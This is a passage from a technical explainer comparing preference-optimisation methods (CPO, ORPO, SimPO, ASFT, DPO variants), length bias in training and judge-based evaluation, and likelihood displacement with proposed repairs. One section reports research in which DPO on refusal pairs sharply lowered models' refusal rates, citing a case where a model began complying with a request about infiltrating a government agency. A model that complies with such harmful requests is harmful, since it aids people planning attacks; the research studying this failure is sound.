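*InPars+* describes CPO as minimising an upper bound on the DPO loss. For any fixed reference model, this is true only if a constant is added to each pair's loss. Suppose training starts from a reference model that gives the preferred response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −47, with beta set to 0.1. The DPO loss then starts at 0.693, CPO's first term starts at 0.474, and the constant is 0.5. Both losses fall as the margin grows, but they weight pairs differently, so the two methods generally lead to different policies.

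Meng and colleagues note that CPO performs strongly in translation, but it did less well in their chat tests. On AlpacaEval 2, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with SFT and then CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 10.8%, against 18.2% with DPO. CPO's responses were also about 50% longer than those of SimPO, Meng and colleagues' own method.

### Length bias

CPO compares total log-probabilities, so it has the length bias that RRHF avoids by averaging per token. Suppose a policy gives a 20-token response a log-probability of −30 nats and a 60-token response −60. The short response scores 30 nats higher in total, but the long one scores 0.5 nats higher per token (−1.0 against −1.5).

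The total log-probability affects how strongly each pair changes the model. With a beta of 0.1, CPO's preference term has a weight of 0.953 if the annotator preferred the long response and 0.047 if the annotator preferred the short one. For the long response's total to match the short one's, training has to raise its average log-probability per token from −1.0 to −0.5, which raises a typical token's probability from 0.37 to 0.61. Over many pairs, the model learns to give long text a high probability per token, and may then write longer responses.

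DPO is partly protected from the effects of length, because the reference model's log-probability also falls as responses get longer. But its margin is still a sum over tokens. Raising the log-probability of every token in the preferred response by 0.1 adds 2 nats to the margin if the response has 20 tokens and 6 if it has 60. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO is sensitive to length and proposes a modified loss. In its experiments, the modified loss shortened responses by 10–40% and improved performance.

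Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the length of held-out responses and their average log-probability per token. A correlation of 1 would mean that longer responses always had higher averages. The correlation was 0.82 after training on total log-probabilities without a reference model, 0.59 after DPO, and 0.34 after SimPO, which uses averages. The SimPO figure is close to that of the SFT model.

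These correlations do not predict how long a model's responses are. In most set-ups, DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, even though DPO had the higher correlation. Preference training also does not always lengthen responses. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO shortened the responses of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model by 3%, while SimPO lengthened those of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model by 17%.

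#### Correcting the evaluation

Length also affects evaluation, because language models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is the rate the regression predicts for answers of equal length. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

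Correcting win rates for response length can change which method appears better. Meng and colleagues trained a Mistral chat model with nine methods. CPO had the second-highest raw win rate at 28.8%, compared with 24.9% for DPO. After the correction, CPO fell to 23.8% and eighth place, while DPO rose to 26.8%.

### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, removed both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. They began with a problem in SFT. When they trained a small model, OPT-350M, only on the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, the log-probabilities of the dispreferred responses rose as well. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a mild penalty on the dispreferred response to the SFT loss:

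loss = −log p(y⁺ | x) − λ log σ( log( odds(y⁺ | x) / odds(y⁻ | x) ) )

odds(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(y | x))

Here p is the exponential of the response's average log-probability per token, rather than the probability of the whole response, so ORPO corrects for length. For the 20-token and 60-token responses above, p is 0.223 and 0.368, and the odds are 0.287 and 0.582. If the annotator preferred the longer response, the odds ratio is 2.03 and the second term of the loss is 0.401 before multiplication by λ.

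Hong and colleagues chose odds because a ratio of probabilities would separate the responses too aggressively in a model that has not yet learnt the task. If one response has probability 0.5 and the other 0.25, the log of the probability ratio is 0.69 and the log of the odds ratio is 1.10. A loss based on odds therefore reaches a given value with a smaller difference in probability. When both probabilities are low, the two log ratios are almost the same.

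Using odds instead of probabilities multiplies each response's term in the gradient by 1 / (1 − p), where p is the response's likelihood. This factor grows with the likelihood, from 1.1 when p is 0.1 to 10 when p is 0.9. Hong and colleagues describe the opposite, saying that it amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low.

After training on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, Phi-2, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters, won 6.35% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO and 0.78% with SFT followed by DPO. The seven-billion-parameter Mistral reached 11.33% with ORPO, slightly above the 10.99% of Zephyr-Beta, which its developers had trained from the same model with SFT and DPO.

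The DPO baselines in these experiments were weak. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained with SFT and DPO produced text that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate. A reward model scored ORPO's responses higher than DPO's in 71% of comparisons at 1.3 billion parameters, but in only 42% at 125 million. ORPO's responses to the same prompt also resembled one another more than DPO's did, so ORPO may reduce variety.

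### SimPO

Meng and colleagues object to the reference model because it takes extra computation and because DPO's implicit reward depends on it, while the trained model generates text from its own probabilities alone. They found that the preferred response had the lower average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly.

Their method, simple preference optimisation (SimPO), uses the average log-probability as the reward:

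loss = −log σ( (β / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β / |y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in response y, and γ is a target for the difference between the two rewards. Because the loss averages over tokens, β is much larger than in DPO, usually 2 to 2.5. Dividing γ by β gives the target in nats per token, so with a β of 2 and a γ of 1, the target is 0.5.

If the 60-token response in the example is preferred, its average leads by exactly 0.5, so the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. If the 20-token response is preferred, the loss is 2.127 and the weight is 0.881. The loss keeps falling after the pair reaches the target, so γ acts like a constant offset in DPO rather than IPO's fixed target.

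Meng and colleagues compared the methods on four models, two taken straight after SFT ("Base") and two that their developers had already tuned for chat ("Instruct"). The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 23.8% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
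| Llama 3 8B, Base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 10.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 28.9% | 28.5% | 44.7% |

On the first model, removing the division by length reduced SimPO's win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the responses became long and repetitive. Setting γ to zero instead reduced the win rate to 16.8%. As γ increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell.

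Length can still affect the average. Averages favour predictable text, so adding it can raise a response's score even if it is filler, whereas totals favour short text. For example, adding 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, to the 20-token response raises its average from −1.5 to −0.8. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's responses were up to 26% longer than DPO's.

SimPO has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed fairly small anyway, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied training data and the model's ability to learn without forgetting. They warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates, although they did not see this with suitable settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes SimPO as less stable than DPO under aggressive training.

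### The same methods under equal tuning

A new method usually gets more careful tuning than its baselines. Meng and colleagues tuned all their baselines, but they tried twelve combinations of β and γ for their own method, SimPO, and only three values of β for DPO, from 0.01 to 0.1. They also used the original form of ORPO, which has no β.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025; ICML 2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tested eight methods with a common procedure and a wider search. They started each method from the same SFT model and tuned both beta and the learning rate for almost all of them.

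The comparison included aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024. Like ORPO, ASFT combines SFT with a term based on odds. Gorbatovski and colleagues show that its loss simplifies to

loss = −(1 + λ) log p(y⁺ | x) − λ log(1 − p(y⁻ | x))

where p is again the exponential of the average log-probability. The second term is therefore Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood penalty, with the average in place of a single token's probability. The average lets the penalty work on whole responses. For the 100-token response in the earlier example, it multiplies each token's gradient by 0.09 instead of 0.00003.

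#### Separating SFT from preference training

Gorbatovski and colleagues noticed that the preference terms of ORPO and ASFT already raise the preferred response's likelihood, so the extra SFT term might be unnecessary after a separate SFT stage. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both stages, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Preference training | Starting model | ORPO | ASFT |
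|---|---|---|---|
| With the SFT term | Base model | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| With the SFT term | SFT model | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| Without the SFT term | SFT model | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4% from the same SFT model. Adding an SFT stage improved ORPO and ASFT only when Gorbatovski and colleagues also removed the SFT term from the second stage. This may explain some of ORPO's low scores in the SimPO comparison, where ORPO started from an SFT model but kept the term.

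They then added beta to both losses as a multiplier on the log-odds. In a set-up with more SFT data, tuning beta raised ORPO's win rate by a further 3.46 points and ASFT's by 8.27. ORPO then matched DPO, but ASFT remained six points behind.

#### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The next table gives results for all eight methods. The third column shows each method's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and the fourth shows the mean over its three best settings. The last column shows the average score of Qwen2.5 14B, trained separately on mathematics, on six sets of problems whose answers a program can check.

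| Method | Reference model | AlpacaEval 2, best | AlpacaEval 2, mean of best three | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 26.8% | 26.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Yes | 28.2% | 27.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | No | 27.7% | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | No | 28.3% | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Yes | 23.2% | 22.5% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Yes | 23.2% | 22.5% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Yes | 23.2% | 22.8% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | No | 20.8% | 20.3% | 30.8% |

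SimPO's lead over DPO shrank to 0.8 points, from 3.8 on Llama 3 8B in the earlier comparison. The two studies used slightly different models, but tuning probably explains part of the change. DPO's best beta here was 0.003, below the range Meng and colleagues searched. The tuning was still not perfectly equal, because SimPO was run with only one learning rate on this model.

The first four methods use pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The last four use pointwise losses, which have separate terms that raise the preferred response's score and lower the dispreferred one's. Cal-DPO includes both kinds of term. All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so if the type of loss makes no difference, the probability of a perfect separation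 in the expected direction is 1 in 70, or 0.014.

The two groups did not separate in every test. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the results on AlpacaEval 2 were close and mixed. On summarising Reddit posts, where most methods won more than 90% of comparisons, the pointwise APO-Zero came first. The groups also overlapped on mathematics with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the general level of the scores for each prompt. Suppose the preferred response in a pair scores 3 and the other scores 1. Lowering both scores by 2 preserves their order and the gap between them, so a pairwise loss of −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) stays at 0.127, but a pointwise loss of −log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻) falls from 1.36 to 0.63. Pointwise training can therefore use some of a model's capacity to adjust levels, which leaves less for pairs that the model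 still ranks wrongly. A very capable model could do both, and a very weak one could not learn the hard pairs anyway, so the difference should appear mainly in models between these extremes.

They tested this idea on artificial data, using tiny networks with one hidden layer of one to eight units. When all the scores for some prompts were higher than for others, pointwise losses removed more of this difference and ranked pairs less accurately at intermediate network sizes. Without such differences, the losses performed equally. These results support the mechanism, but networks this small are weak evidence about language models.

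The paper's broader conclusion is that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses matters more than the exact score. This holds for the comparison between DPO's log-ratio and ORPO's odds, but not for every score the researchers tried. In one test they replaced DPO's log-ratio with −β π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x), a score from another variant of DPO. On mathematics with Qwen2.5 14B, this lowered the pairwise result by over four points, from 32.8% to 28.4%. Switching to the pointwise loss with the same new score lowered the result by only about one more point, to 27.5%.

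#### What the comparison implies for the reference model

With good settings, SimPO and ORPO matched the pairwise methods that use a reference model, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that methods with a reference model were generally more stable across learning rates and values of beta. ORPO, for example, had the highest single score on Llama 3.1 8B but the lowest mean of the four pairwise methods over its three best settings.

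All eight methods reached at least 95% of their full score with about 10% of the SFT data, or about 21,000 examples. With only 1–5%, DPO and IPO did best. Removing the reference model therefore saves some computation in each run, but may require more runs to find good settings or more SFT data beforehand.

| Method | What it saves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | The reference model | Bias from total log-probabilities; long responses in chat |
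| ORPO | The reference model and, in its original form, the SFT stage | Much lower scores in one stage than in two; less varied responses; sensitivity to settings |
| SimPO | The reference model | No explicit limit on drift; γ needs tuning |
| ASFT | The same as ORPO | Effort spent on score levels; lower scores than DPO even after tuning |

### What judge-based benchmarks can show

Most of these comparisons use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo both writes the baseline answers and judges whether a model's answers are better. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions and does not correct for answer length. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another.

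MT-Bench separates methods less well than AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues trained the Llama 3 chat model in nine ways. The resulting models scored between 6.7 and 7.0 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, while their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 26.9% to 44.7%. Meng and colleagues attribute the narrow range on MT-Bench to the benchmark's small size and scoring method.

Even on AlpacaEval 2, small differences between methods are inconclusive. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard error of each win rate was about 0.8 points, so ORPO's lead of 1.4 points over DPO could be due to chance. The standard error accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues also used scores on the same benchmarks to choose each method's best settings, which favours methods with more settings to try or less stable results.

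The evidence for a gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is stronger. On Llama 3.1 8B the gap was several points, and it remained when the three best settings were averaged. A different judge, Kimi K2.5, also scored every pairwise method above every pointwise one on MT-Bench. The mathematics results with the larger Qwen model, which don't rely on a judge, also favor pairwise methods.

A high win rate shows that a judge likes a model's answers to a certain set of questions, but users may disagree. On AlpacaEval 2, the version of Gemma 2 that Meng and colleagues trained with SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, far above the 55.0% of a GPT-4 Turbo model from April 2024. In Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, this version placed 25th and the original Gemma 2 placed 36th. That was the best result for a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but a much smaller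 improvement than one would expect from the win rate.

A judge may also miss abilities that training has damaged. The table compares scores on AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for the Llama 3 chat model in the same study.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 50.7% |
| ORPO | 28.5% | 64.6% |
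| CPO | 28.9% | 67.4% |

The two methods with the largest gains in win rate lost the most in mathematics. Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term protected its score. This cannot be the whole explanation, because RRHF also has an SFT term and lowered the Mistral SFT model's score from 28.1% to 4.8%, while KTO has none and raised it to 38.5%. They list other possible causes, including the training data, the settings, the format of the test prompts, and a loss that widened the margin without making the preferred responses more likely.

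## Why the preferred response can lose probability too

A preference loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as in the second outcome of the worked example for DPO. Several research groups have seen this in training, and Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement. They define it for a single pair as training that lowers both the loss and the log-probability of the preferred response. For a whole dataset, they compare the average log-probability of the preferred responses before and after training.

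When the preferred response loses probability, other responses must gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. Suppose the preferred answer to a question is "Yes". The displacement is benign if the probability moves to "yes" in lower case, but catastrophic if it moves to "No", because the model becomes more likely to give the opposite of the answer the annotator chose.

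A drop in the preferred response's probability matters less when the response is long. A particular 100-token answer may have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, so the model will almost never write exactly that text, and a drop to 10⁻⁴⁵ has no visible effect on its own. Users notice only if good answers as a group become less likely and bad ones more likely.

### Pairs of single tokens

Suppose that each response is one token and that training can change every logit freely. By the softmax gradient given earlier, raising log p(y⁺) pushes every logit down in proportion to its token's probability, with an extra push of +1 on the preferred token. Lowering log p(y⁻) pushes every logit up in the same proportion, with an extra push of −1 on the dispreferred token. The proportional parts cancel, so the preferred token's logit rises at rate 1, the dispreferred token's logit falls at rate 1, and the other logits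 do not change. The preferred token's log-probability then changes at the rate 1 − p⁺ + p⁻, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the two tokens' probabilities. This rate is never negative, so the preferred token cannot lose probability.

A language model computes its logits from a hidden state, and that changes the result. Suppose a model must answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", and each token's row in the unembedding matrix W has only two numbers. The annotator prefers "No" to "Never". The table compares training that can change each logit independently with training that can change only the hidden state. All rates omit the weight that the loss gives the pair.

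| Token | Row of W | Probability | Log-probability rate, free logits | Logit rate, hidden state only | Log-probability rate, hidden state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Never (dispreferred) | (2, −1) | 0.1 | −1.5 | −3 | −2.7 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | 0.3 | −0.5 | 2 | 2.3 |

Training moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" row minus the "Never" row, which is (−1, 1). Each logit changes by the dot product of its row with this direction. Subtracting the probability-weighted average change, −0.3, from each logit's change gives the change in log-probability in the last column. The margin between "No" and "Never" widens at a rate of 2, as the loss requires, but "No" becomes less likely and "Yes" becomes more likely. This happens because the rows for "No" and "Never" both extend the same way along the first coordinate, and "Never" extends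 further. The quickest way to separate them is to move the hidden state back along that coordinate, towards "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for very small training steps. Write W⁺ and W⁻ for the rows of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. The preferred token's log-probability changes at the rate

m − (1 − p⁺ + p⁻) (W⁺ · W⁻) − Σ_z p_z W_z · (W⁺ − W⁻)

where the sum runs over all other tokens z, and m is never negative. The second term lowers the preferred token if its row is similar to the dispreferred token's row. The third lowers it if other likely tokens have rows that point along W⁺ − W⁻. In the example, with only the hidden state training, the three terms are 0.9, −1.0 and −0.6, which add up to −0.7.

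If W is trained too, m also includes (1 − p⁺ + p⁻) times the squared length of the hidden state. The hidden state that gives the example's probabilities is about (2.48, 4.28), so this term is 12.2, which is enough to make the probability of "No" rise. The example therefore isolates one effect without showing that it outweighs the others. The theorem assumes that training can set the hidden state directly, but in a real network the hidden state depends on all the weights in the layers below, so only experiments can show which effect is larger.

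The theory also predicts which tokens gain. The log-probability of each remaining token z changes by an amount shared by all of them plus a term proportional to W_z · (W⁺ − W⁻). The rows of W partly encode meaning, so subtracting the row for "Never" from the row for "No" removes much of what the two words share. The resulting vector may have little to do with "No" and may point towards its opposite.

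### Experiments with a single prompt

To test whether this happens in practice, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask the model whether it agrees with a statement. They first trained three models with SFT to give the preferred one-token answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

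| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Preferred token's probability | Worse tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

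The preferred token lost probability in every case. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred token, such as "yes" or "Yes" with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning.

Displacement does not require limited model capacity, multiple training examples or tokens, or an SFT stage before DPO. Earlier explanations had pointed to these factors, and each may make displacement worse in larger runs. But in these experiments, Razin and colleagues found it in models of up to eight billion parameters trained on a single example with one-token answers. They also found it in base models that had skipped SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO.

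Training on additional examples can lower the preferred response's probability further in two ways. The examples can contradict each other directly, when the preferred answer to one prompt is the dispreferred answer to another. They can also interfere without contradicting each other. Suppose one prompt trains "Sure" over "Maybe", and a second prompt has the preferred answer "No" but the model already assigns "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" after it. If the hidden states for the two prompts are similar, training on the first also raises the probability of "Sure" after the second, and "No" loses probability.

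### Longer responses and the CHES score

In longer responses, training on each token also affects the others through W. As shown earlier, training on the token that follows one text changes the logits after another text in proportion to the dot product of the two hidden states. Lowering the probability of the dispreferred response's tokens therefore changes the logits at every position of the preferred response. Raising the probability of one token in the preferred response also changes the logits at its other positions.

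Razin and colleagues' theorem for longer responses has one term for each pair of positions, where one position is in the preferred response and the other is in either response. Each term is the dot product of the hidden states at the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's token probabilities. Most of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they examined. When the coefficients are positive, similarity between the hidden states of the two responses lowers the preferred response's probability, while similarity among the preferred response's own hidden states raises it.

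Setting every coefficient to one gives a simple measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the dispreferred one. The score is the dot product of H⁺ and H⁻ minus the squared length of H⁺. If H⁺ is (3, 1) and H⁻ is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If H⁻ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data and no training.

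To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then ran DPO on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, the preferred responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, for all three models. In the subsets with low scores, the preferred responses became more likely.

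Two other measures failed the same test. The first was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, which other researchers had proposed as a cause of displacement. The second was the dot product of the two responses' final hidden states. Two responses can share few words and still be similar in the way that matters for training, and the reverse is also possible.

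The score depends on length because it sums dot products between hidden states. Over 99% of these dot products were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms. When filtering data, Razin and colleagues replace the sums with averages, which removes most of this dependence on length.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting compliance

Safety training often produces pairs of similar responses. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more harmful requests, though both already refused most. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses had the same label, the researchers used a reward model to choose between them.

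After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) highlights a prompt that asked how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. Gemma refused it before training but complied afterwards.

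For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of one refusal relative to the other, much like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never". This result cannot be a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because training rewarded only refusal. The responses were also sampled from the models as they were when training began, so starting with on-policy data did not prevent the failure.

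Razin and colleagues then compared three remedies. Adding an SFT term on the preferred response stopped the refusal rate from falling. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. Replacing the pairs with human-labelled responses from a varied set of models also avoided displacement.

Pairs with two refusals, or with two harmful answers, generally had higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, reduced the refusal rate. A developer with refusal labels could perhaps remove these pairs without computing the score, but the score works without labels. Filtering the data down to 15% of the pairs or fewer gave similar results, but when more pairs were kept, the refusal rate fell again.

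### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland identified another way for probability to move to the wrong tokens, which they call the squeezing effect. It occurs when training lowers the probability of a token that is already unlikely. The table shows this effect, again using tokens A, B and C with logits 2, 1 and 0, after a step of size one to lower log p(C). The last column adds a step of the same size to raise log p(B).

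| Token | Start | After lowering C | After lowering C and raising B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.488 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.190 | 0.488 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.022 | 0.024 |

Lowering the probability of C also lowers that of B, and the probability they both lose goes to A. As shown earlier, the most likely token gains the most when another token is lowered, and this effect is strongest when the lowered token is unlikely. Off-policy dispreferred responses contain many unlikely tokens, because the model would rarely have written those responses itself. Repeated steps against them can concentrate probability on whatever was already most likely.

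Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured changes of this kind when they trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. The preferred response's log-likelihood fell by 11.90 nats, which made it about 150,000 times less likely. The dispreferred response's fell by 26.35 nats, so the margin still widened by 14.45. The log-likelihood of the model's own most probable tokens rose by 5.85 nats.

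Ren and Sutherland suggested that squeezing causes likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues object that it cannot do so in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, where responses are single tokens and the hidden state is fixed. The last column of the table shows why. If B is the preferred token, it gains more probability from being raised than it loses when C is lowered. The preferred token can lose probability only if the hidden state changes too.

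This objection is weaker for longer responses. Once the two responses diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so raising the probability of a preferred token does not directly offset the squeeze at any position in the dispreferred response. The squeeze can then reach the preferred response through the shared weights. Both mechanisms may operate in an ordinary training run, and the changes that Mouiche and Bahi measured do not distinguish between them.

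### Gradient entanglement

One condition covers every case in which a loss depends only on the margin. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability with respect to all the weights, and g⁻ the same gradient for the dispreferred response. A small training step moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻, so the two log-probabilities change at the rates

preferred: g⁺ · g⁺ − g⁺ · g⁻

dispreferred: g⁺ · g⁻ − g⁻ · g⁻

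The preferred response loses probability whenever g⁺ · g⁻ is larger than g⁺ · g⁺. Hui Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling between the two gradients gradient entanglement. In the example with "No" and "Never", if training changes only the hidden state, g⁺ · g⁺ is 0.29, g⁺ · g⁻ is 0.99 and g⁻ · g⁻ is 3.69. The rates are therefore −0.70 for the preferred response and −2.70 for the rejected one, as before. The margin still widens, because the difference between the two rates is the squared length of g⁺ − g⁻.

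Displacement thus requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the dispreferred gradient to be large enough. Similar responses meet the first requirement. Unlikely dispreferred responses help meet the second, because the push on an unlikely token stays near its maximum. If g⁻ is ten times as long as g⁺, even a modest overlap in direction lowers the probability of the preferred response.

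The condition also explains why changing the shape of a margin loss does not remove the problem. DPO, IPO and a hinge loss all move the weights along g⁺ − g⁻, and differ only in how large each pair's updates are and how long they continue. IPO can limit the drop in the preferred response's probability by stopping at its target, but its early steps on a single pair go in the same direction as DPO's.

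### Repairs that protect the preferred response

One group of repairs adds force in the direction of g⁺. Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, proposed DPO-Positive, which penalises the policy if the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Writing r⁺ and r⁻ for the log of each response's probability ratio between the policy and the reference model, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β [ r⁺ − r⁻ − λ max(0, −r⁺) ] )

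In the worked example for DPO, r⁺ and r⁻ were 2 and −3 in the first outcome, and −3 and −8 in the second. DPO's loss was 0.474 for both. With a λ of 2, DPO-Positive leaves the first loss unchanged and raises the second to 0.744, which is worse than the starting value of 0.693. DPO-Positive's penalty multiplies the upward push on the preferred response by 1 + λ while that response is less likely than it was at the start of training, and has no effect otherwise.

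In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Richard Pang and colleagues (2024) add the SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss. CPO does the same without a reference model. Razin and colleagues prove that an SFT term with weight λ adds λ g⁺ · g⁺, which is never negative, to the preferred response's rate of change. This effect also lasts longer than DPO's, which fades as the margin grows.

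The SFT term has to be strong enough, and it controls only one response. In the example with "No" and "Never", DPO with a beta of 0.1 starts with a factor of 0.05 on each rate, so λ must exceed about 0.12 to stop "No" from falling. At that threshold, "No" stays level, but a little probability still moves from "Never" to "Yes". This may help explain why filtering did better than an SFT term in the refusal experiment. An SFT term can also hold back preference learning, as it did for ORPO when Gorbatovski and colleagues kept the term after a separate SFT stage.

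Anchored preference optimisation (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores each response separately. Its APO-Zero version minimises −σ(βr⁺) + σ(βr⁻). A fall in the preferred response's probability raises the first term, but a larger fall in the dispreferred response's probability can still lower the total. With a beta of 0.1, the loss starts at zero and reaches −0.124 for the first outcome in the worked example and −0.116 for the second, so it favours the first only slightly. At the start of training, both terms have equal weight and the step has the same direction as DPO's. As the dispreferred response becomes much less likely, the push on it fades, so the push on the preferred response becomes relatively stronger. Another version, APO-Down, deliberately lowers the probability of both responses and is meant for models that already write better answers than the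 preferred ones in the data.

### Repairs that limit the push or the lost probability

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push on the dispreferred response once it has become unlikely. It replaces r⁻ in the DPO loss with g r⁻, where

g = σ( 50 (s − 0.10) )

and s is the exponential of the response's average log-probability per token. If s is 0.2, g is 0.99 and the method behaves like DPO. If s is 0.05, g is 0.08 and most of the push disappears. Shrinking r⁻ also makes the margin look smaller to the loss, so the preferred response continues to receive an upward push for longer. A second version bases the gate on the least likely tenth of the response's tokens.

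The table gives Mouiche and Bahi's results for Pythia-410M as changes in nats from the SFT model. "Extended SFT", Ren and Sutherland's remedy for squeezing, trains on both responses before DPO to make the dispreferred one less unlikely. DPO-Shift scales down the dispreferred term for all pairs, and Cal-DPO adds fixed targets for the implicit rewards.

| Method | Margin | Preferred response | Unrelated responses |
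|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, average token | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Cal-DPO prevented displacement almost as well as the gate did, and IPO nearly prevented it. The methods that avoided displacement also ended with smaller margins, so part of their advantage may come from changing the model less. That cannot be the whole explanation, because extended SFT reached a similar margin and the preferred response still lost more than 12 nats. The gate based on the least likely tokens never removes more than 56% of the push, so a moderate reduction was enough here. Mouiche and Bahi report that gating also helped on three larger models, including two with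 seven billion parameters.

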